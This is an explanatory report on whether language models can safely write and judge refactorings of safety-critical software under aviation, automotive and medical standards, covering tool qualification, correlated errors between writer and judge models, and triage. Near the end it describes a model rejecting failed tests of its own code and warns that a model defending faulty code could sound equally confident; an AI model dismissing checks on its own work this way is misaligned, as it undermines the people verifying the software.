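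The same formula applies to hours of operation. For failures that could destroy a large passenger aircraft, aviation regulators expect a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years of continuous operation on one test rig, or 342 years on a thousand.

A fault rate per change can't be converted directly into a failure rate per hour, because one faulty refactoring may alter a log message that nobody reads while another may disable a brake. No realistic amount of successful testing can demonstrate the very low failure rate that safety-critical software needs. Aviation standards require several kinds of evidence about how a company developed and checked its software, rather than assigning the software a numerical failure rate.

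### What aviation rules require after a change

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It has five levels, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as a way to meet their regulations, though companies can propose another.

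The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) give nearly identical guidance for modifying approved software. Both call for a change impact analysis. The company works out how far the change reaches and what it must check again, then carries out those checks and summarizes the results.

EASA's list of what the analysis should cover includes the requirements, design, code, interfaces, configuration data, processor and development tools. The analysis should also cover parts of the system that the change affects but doesn't modify. For the Extract Method bug from the first section, it would have to cover every caller that could pass an empty array.

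The list has no exemption for refactorings. If engineers can show that a refactoring affects only one function, they may have less to recheck, but they still have to support the claim that the behavior hasn't changed.

### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

A company that relies on a tool's output without checking it generally has to qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool is dependable enough for that use. DO-178C defines when this is necessary, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to do it. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, describes three criteria:

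1. The tool could insert an error into the aircraft software. A code generator is one example.
2. The tool could fail to detect an error, and the company uses its result to skip or reduce other checks.
3. The tool could fail to detect an error, but its result replaces only the check that the tool performs. A program that checks whether code follows formatting rules is one example.

Together with the software level, these criteria determine the tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 is the strictest:

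| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error and replaces other checks | Criterion 3: could miss an error in its own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that writes refactorings falls under criterion 1. Qualifying it for Level A would mean meeting standards similar to those for the flight software, including detailed requirements for the tool and tests that trace back to them. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model, whose behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, so the practical alternative is to check everything it writes.

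A model that judges refactorings falls under criterion 2 or 3, depending on how a company uses its verdicts. Criterion 3 applies if a verdict of "safe" replaces one reviewer's reading of the code, but criterion 2 applies if the verdict is also the reason for not rerunning the tests.

Pothon explains the difference by comparing the checks DO-178C requires to overlapping filters, where one can catch what another misses. A company that uses a tool to justify dropping a check other than the one the tool performs is claiming that the tool is thorough enough to make the dropped check unnecessary. For Levels A and B, the tool must then be qualified to TQL-4, which requires a description of everything the tool does and evidence that the tool matches it.

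TQL-5 is less demanding because it focuses on whether the tool meets the user's needs in the user's environment. But the company still has to write down what the judge should do. Current models fail the requirement "flag every refactoring that alters behavior". A model might meet the requirement "flag at least 80% of them", but a check that could miss one fault in five is a poor replacement for a thorough review.

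Model updates are another difficulty. EASA includes new tool versions among the changes that an impact analysis should cover, but a company that uses a model over the internet may not control when the provider changes it. Changing a setting can also matter. As described earlier, GPT-5.4 caught far fewer behavior changes when researchers set its temperature to zero.

### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, also requires an impact analysis before a change. It classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and by how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the malfunction. If that likelihood is high, the tool doesn't need qualification.

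An AI writer could therefore be acceptable without tool qualification if strong checks follow it. But if the main check is an AI judge, the company has to classify the judge too. A judge that misses 17% of faults provides weak evidence that the process will catch the writer's errors.

IEC 62304, which covers medical device software, has no equivalent of DO-330's five levels, but its rules for changes are especially relevant to refactoring. The manufacturer must determine whether a change could create a new cause of harm or interfere with an existing safety measure, then repeat the affected development work and verify the result.

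Imagine an insulin pump that calculates every dose twice:

```c
int dose1 = dose_from_table(glucose);
int dose2 = dose_from_formula(glucose);
if (dose1 != dose2) stop_pump();
deliver(dose1);
```

If the table and the formula agree for every possible glucose reading, a model might remove the apparent duplication:

```c
deliver(dose_from_table(glucose));
```

Both versions of the pump software deliver the same dose on every input, and a symbolic checker could prove it. But if a hardware fault corrupts the table in memory, the old version stops the pump, while the new one delivers the wrong dose because it lacks the duplicate calculation that guarded against such faults. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the memory works correctly.

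### Properties that equal outputs do not ensure

A refactoring can preserve a program's output but increase its worst-case running time. This matters in a flight control program, which may have to finish a calculation every few milliseconds. Suppose a refactoring replaces merge sort with quicksort, another sorting method that returns the same sorted list. For 1,000 numbers, merge sort needs at most 8,977 comparisons. A simple quicksort needs about 11,000 on average but 499,500 in the worst case, which can occur when the list is already sorted. Differential testing that compares only the outputs would not detect this, and timing the tests would not reveal it either if they used only randomly ordered lists.

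A model may replace a loop with a recursive function because it looks neater, but the recursive version can use much more memory. Each unfinished call usually takes up space on the stack, a limited area of memory for function calls. If each call needs 48 bytes, processing 1,000 items with one nested call per item takes about 48 kilobytes, and a small controller may have only 8 kilobytes. The same code would still pass its tests on a desktop computer, which has far more memory.

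EASA lists stack overflow, timing problems, interrupts and dynamic allocation (requesting memory while the program runs) among the foreseeable sources of error, and recommends planning for such errors during design. For the two highest software levels, it also recommends considering protection that works while the program runs, because static analysis alone may not be enough.

Engineers can analyze some of these properties without relying on tests. Airbus, for example, uses formal tools to calculate limits on execution time and stack use from the compiled program. Engineers would have to recalculate these limits after a refactoring, even if the program's outputs were provably unchanged.

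Safety standards require traceability, which means links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose a requirement to limit a rudder's angle is linked to a function called `set_rudder`, and a refactoring moves the limit into a new function called `clamp`. The code still works, but the link now points to the wrong place. If another team later changes `clamp` for a different purpose, the links won't show that the rudder depends on it.

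EASA also distinguishes data coupling from control coupling. Two components have data coupling if one depends on data that the other sets, and control coupling if one influences when or how the other runs. Moving a calculation between components can change either kind of coupling without changing the result, so engineers may have to analyze both again.

**Structural coverage.** This measures which parts of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the original code chooses one of four speeds with a chain of `if` statements. Testing every branch requires at least four tests. A model then replaces the chain with a table:

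```c
return speed_limit[mode];   // a table with four entries
```

If a model replaces branches with a four-entry lookup table, one test can execute the entire function even if the other three entries are wrong. Refactoring can also make full test coverage harder to reach. If a model adds a check for a null pointer that no caller ever passes, the program's results don't change, but ordinary tests can't reach the new branch. Engineers then have to justify that branch or remove it.

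**Compiled code.** The processor runs machine code, and a compiler can treat two similar pieces of source code differently. This C code waits for a device to become ready:

```c
volatile int *status = DEVICE_STATUS;
while (*status == 0) { }
```

The word `volatile` tells the compiler that the value can change at any time, so the program must keep reading it. Now suppose a refactoring moves the loop into a function but leaves out that word:

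```c
void wait_until_ready(int *status) {
    while (*status == 0) { }
}
```

An optimizing compiler may now produce code that reads the value only once and waits forever. A test passes if the device is already ready or if compiler optimizations are off.

Comparing machine code can also make a refactoring much easier to approve. If engineers rename a local variable and the compiler produces identical machine code, the program's outputs, timing and memory use can't have changed. The engineers still have to update the documentation, but they don't need a model to judge whether the program's behavior changed.

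### Proofs as evidence

Another standard, DO-333, explains how aircraft companies can use mathematical methods to meet DO-178C. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, the analysis has to be sound, which means it must "never assert that the property holds when in fact it does not." A model's verdict doesn't meet this condition, because even Ugare and Chandra's agent accepted 12 of 70 inequivalent pairs.

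A machine-checked proof can meet the condition even if a model wrote it, because the company relies only on the checker. This idea predates current language models. Wagner and Cofer investigated for NASA whether a complex verification tool could produce a proof certificate for a separate program to check. The company would then qualify the checker instead of the tool.

The same arrangement could work for a model that writes equivalence proofs. The model would not need qualification if the company always checked its output before relying on it. The proof checker would need qualification, and so would any program that translates the source code into the checker's mathematical language, unless people check each translation.

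Two other conditions limit what a proof can replace. Military Embedded Systems describes separate coverage objectives for companies that use proofs instead of some tests. These companies must also show that what they proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program. *DO-333 case studies*, from another NASA project, works through avionics examples using three kinds of formal analysis, including theorem proving. Cofer and Miller presented the examples as illustrations of the evidence, not as a complete certification effort.

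Certification under DO-178C depends on whether software meets its requirements, not on whether it matches an earlier version. An equivalence proof helps indirectly. If the old function met its requirements, a new one that always returns the same results meets every requirement that concerns only those results. Requirements for timing, memory and safety measures such as the pump's duplicate calculation need separate evidence.

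Companies also have to state exactly what the proof covers. Charalambous and colleagues note that even safety-critical code rarely has machine-checkable specifications for individual functions. A model can draft these specifications, but the team's method doesn't rule out a new version that runs forever, which is a serious gap for software that controls a machine.

For a typical Level A refactoring, an engineering team could combine these methods as follows:

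1. Write down which results, errors, side effects and time limits must stay the same, and identify any safety measures in the code.
2. Compile both versions and compare the machine code. If it is identical, the remaining work is mostly updating documents and links.
3. Otherwise, prove equivalence where a sound checker supports the code, and use differential testing for the rest.
4. Rerun the tests on the real hardware or a representative copy, and measure coverage again.
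5. Recalculate the limits on execution time and memory use.
6. Update the links between requirements, code and tests, and have someone other than the author review the change and the evidence.

These steps apply whether a person or a model wrote the refactoring. A smaller change may need less work, but the impact analysis has to show why.

### Do a writer and a judge make the same mistakes?

Independent checks are valuable because one can catch what another misses. Suppose two judges each miss 17.1% of faulty refactorings. If their misses are independent, only 2.9% (0.171²) of faulty refactorings will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 17.1% will still get through.

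Two judges can make the same mistakes without having anything in common, because some faults are hard to see. Suppose that 80% of faults are easy and each judge misses 5% of them. The other 20% are hard and each judge misses 65.5% of them, so each judge misses 17.1% of all faults. Both judges miss the same fault in 8.8% of cases, about three times the share you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

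In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of the same program, each written separately by human programmers. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

The study of contest programs by Sun and colleagues suggests that models from different companies also tend to misjudge the same program pairs. OpenAI's o4-mini repeatedly misjudged 55 correctly labeled pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged at least 19 of these (35%) and Gemini 3 Flash at least 24 (44%), while o4-mini's error rate on the whole set was roughly 15%. Using a different company's model therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

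Using the same model to write and check a refactoring could make the problem worse. If a model wrongly treats Java as wrapping plain numbers in objects before a method call, it may write a refactoring that relies on this and then approve it because of the same error. *Who Verifies the Builder* (Sion and April, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this.

They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services, including one for documents and payments, and write tests for them. Then a second session of the same model, which couldn't see the first conversation, wrote its own tests. It worked first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. In a separate condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the second job. The researchers ran all the tests on 46 versions with deliberately inserted faults:

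| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the session that wrote the code | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a new session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, in a new session | 85.1% |

One of the faults could make the payment service charge a customer twice. The service uses a key to recognize repeated requests. The key should belong to the customer, but the faulty version tied it to the login session, so the service wouldn't recognize a retry made after the customer logged in again. The tests from the original session never caught this fault or a similar one, while the tests from the new session caught them in 6 out of 10 attempts.

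A new session therefore helped even with the same model, and switching to another company's model didn't help further. But this doesn't show that models can reliably find their own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5's code passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the second session had none of that model's own mistakes to find. The researchers compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5's lower score could be due to weaker ability at this task. The faults also came from only three small services, one of which showed almost no difference.

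Ugare and Chandra's results don't show how well a model judges its own work either. In their experiment with 200 patches, an agent using Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the patches, and Claude models judged them with up to 93% accuracy.

To test whether using the same model to write and judge refactorings adds risk, researchers could have several models write refactorings, confirm the faulty ones with counterexamples, and then have every model judge all of them. It adds risk if models miss their own faults more often than other models' faults of similar difficulty. Without such results, a company has no basis for multiplying the writer's and judge's error rates as if they were independent.

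DO-178C requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, which generally means that someone other than the developer does the checking. Its definition of independence also allows a tool to do the equivalent of a human check. The standard dates from 2011 and doesn't address whether two sessions of one language model count as independent, so a company would have to agree on that with the regulator.

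### What regulators have said about AI tools

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that an AI tool may not need qualification if a company fully and independently verifies the tool's output. Under the same position, a company that relies on the output for a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is close to the existing rule for ordinary tools.

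An AI could therefore work on aircraft software under this approach if the company checks all its output "fully and independently" by other means. A verdict from a second unqualified model would be hard to present as full verification, especially if that model tends to miss the same errors as the first.

Most other recent guidance concerns AI that operates inside an aircraft or medical device, not AI that helps write conventional software. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft that extends its AI guidance to more AI techniques and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise deals mainly with assuring the safety of AI in aviation. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) is an internal policy for the agency's employees and contractors.

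The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on software validation is more useful for refactoring than its much newer January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. In the older guidance, the FDA warns that a small local change can affect a whole system. It expects manufacturers to analyze the effects of a change and retest parts that they didn't mean to alter, whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

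More specific rules may be coming. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, reported in June that the draft international standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also listed ED-324, an aviation standard for AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

### Translating C to Rust

In 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The program aims to automatically translate old C code into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. Much of the software in vehicles, aircraft and medical devices is written in C, so a reliable translator could be valuable there.

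Translation isn't refactoring in the usual sense, but it raises the same problem in a harder form, because some of the old program's behavior shouldn't survive. Here is a C function that reads a sensor value from an array:

```c
int read_sensor(int *values, int i) {
    return values[i];
}
```

A natural Rust version is:

```rust
fn read_sensor(values: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
    values[i]
}
```

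The two functions return the same value for every valid position. If `i` is past the end of the array, the C version has undefined behavior and often returns whatever is stored there. The Rust version detects the error and "panics", which normally stops that part of the program.

The translation satisfies refinement because the new program may do anything where the old one's behavior was undefined. It also removes a security risk, but stopping isn't always safe. A flight controller that used to read one stray value and recover in the next cycle might now shut down during a landing. Engineers have to decide what should happen in that case because they can't rely on the old code's behavior.

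Integer overflow causes a related problem. With Rust's default settings, a sum that is too large for its type causes a panic in a debug build but wraps around in a release build. A team that tests only the debug build is therefore not testing how the release build it ships will handle overflow.

Translating code into a new language also means using a new compiler, which can introduce errors too. The change impact analysis has to include the compiler as well as the translated code, because correct verdicts about individual functions don't rule out compiler errors.

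### Model verdicts as triage

Using model verdicts for triage is less risky. The team rejects or repairs the refactorings the model flags early on, but still checks all the others in full. In the example at the start of this section, the judge flags 222 of 1,000 refactorings, and about three-quarters of those warnings are correct, so the number of faulty refactorings that reach the full checks falls from 200 to 34.

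False acceptances do less damage here because the later checks can still catch them. False alarms waste some time, but the team can discard a refactoring that isn't worth investigating, since refactorings, unlike bug fixes, are rarely urgent. There is also a good argument that the judge doesn't need qualification, because the company doesn't skip any required check because of its verdict.

Verdicts can also tell engineers where to look first, especially if a warning includes an input that they can run on both versions.

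The main argument against triage is that people may trust the verdicts too much. Suppose the later checks normally catch 90% of faults. Without the judge, 20 of the 200 faulty refactorings get through. With the judge, about 3 of the 34 it misses get through, as long as the reviewers stay equally careful and the team fixes or discards everything the judge flagged. But seeing "safe" could make the reviewers careless. If they catch less than about 42% of the remaining faults, more than 20 get through, so the software is less safe than it would be without the judge, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

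EASA warns that people can trust AI systems too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." As a precaution, a team can hide verdicts of "safe" until the reviewers have reached their own conclusions. It can also insert known faults into accepted refactorings and measure how many the reviewers find.

Automatic gates can also block correct programs. In Sion and April's experiment, a rule that blocked any program failing the new session's tests stopped correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. Many of the failures came from a mistake in the researchers' test software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. After they fixed it, the rule still blocked 8 of the 15, often because a test required something that the specification left open. Developers who see this many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

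The researchers learned of the mistake in the tests partly because the model that wrote the code had rejected the failed tests as broken. The model was right, but a model defending faulty code could give an equally confident explanation. Sion and April therefore leave the release decision to a person, who can see which tests failed, what the model disputed and what nobody checked.
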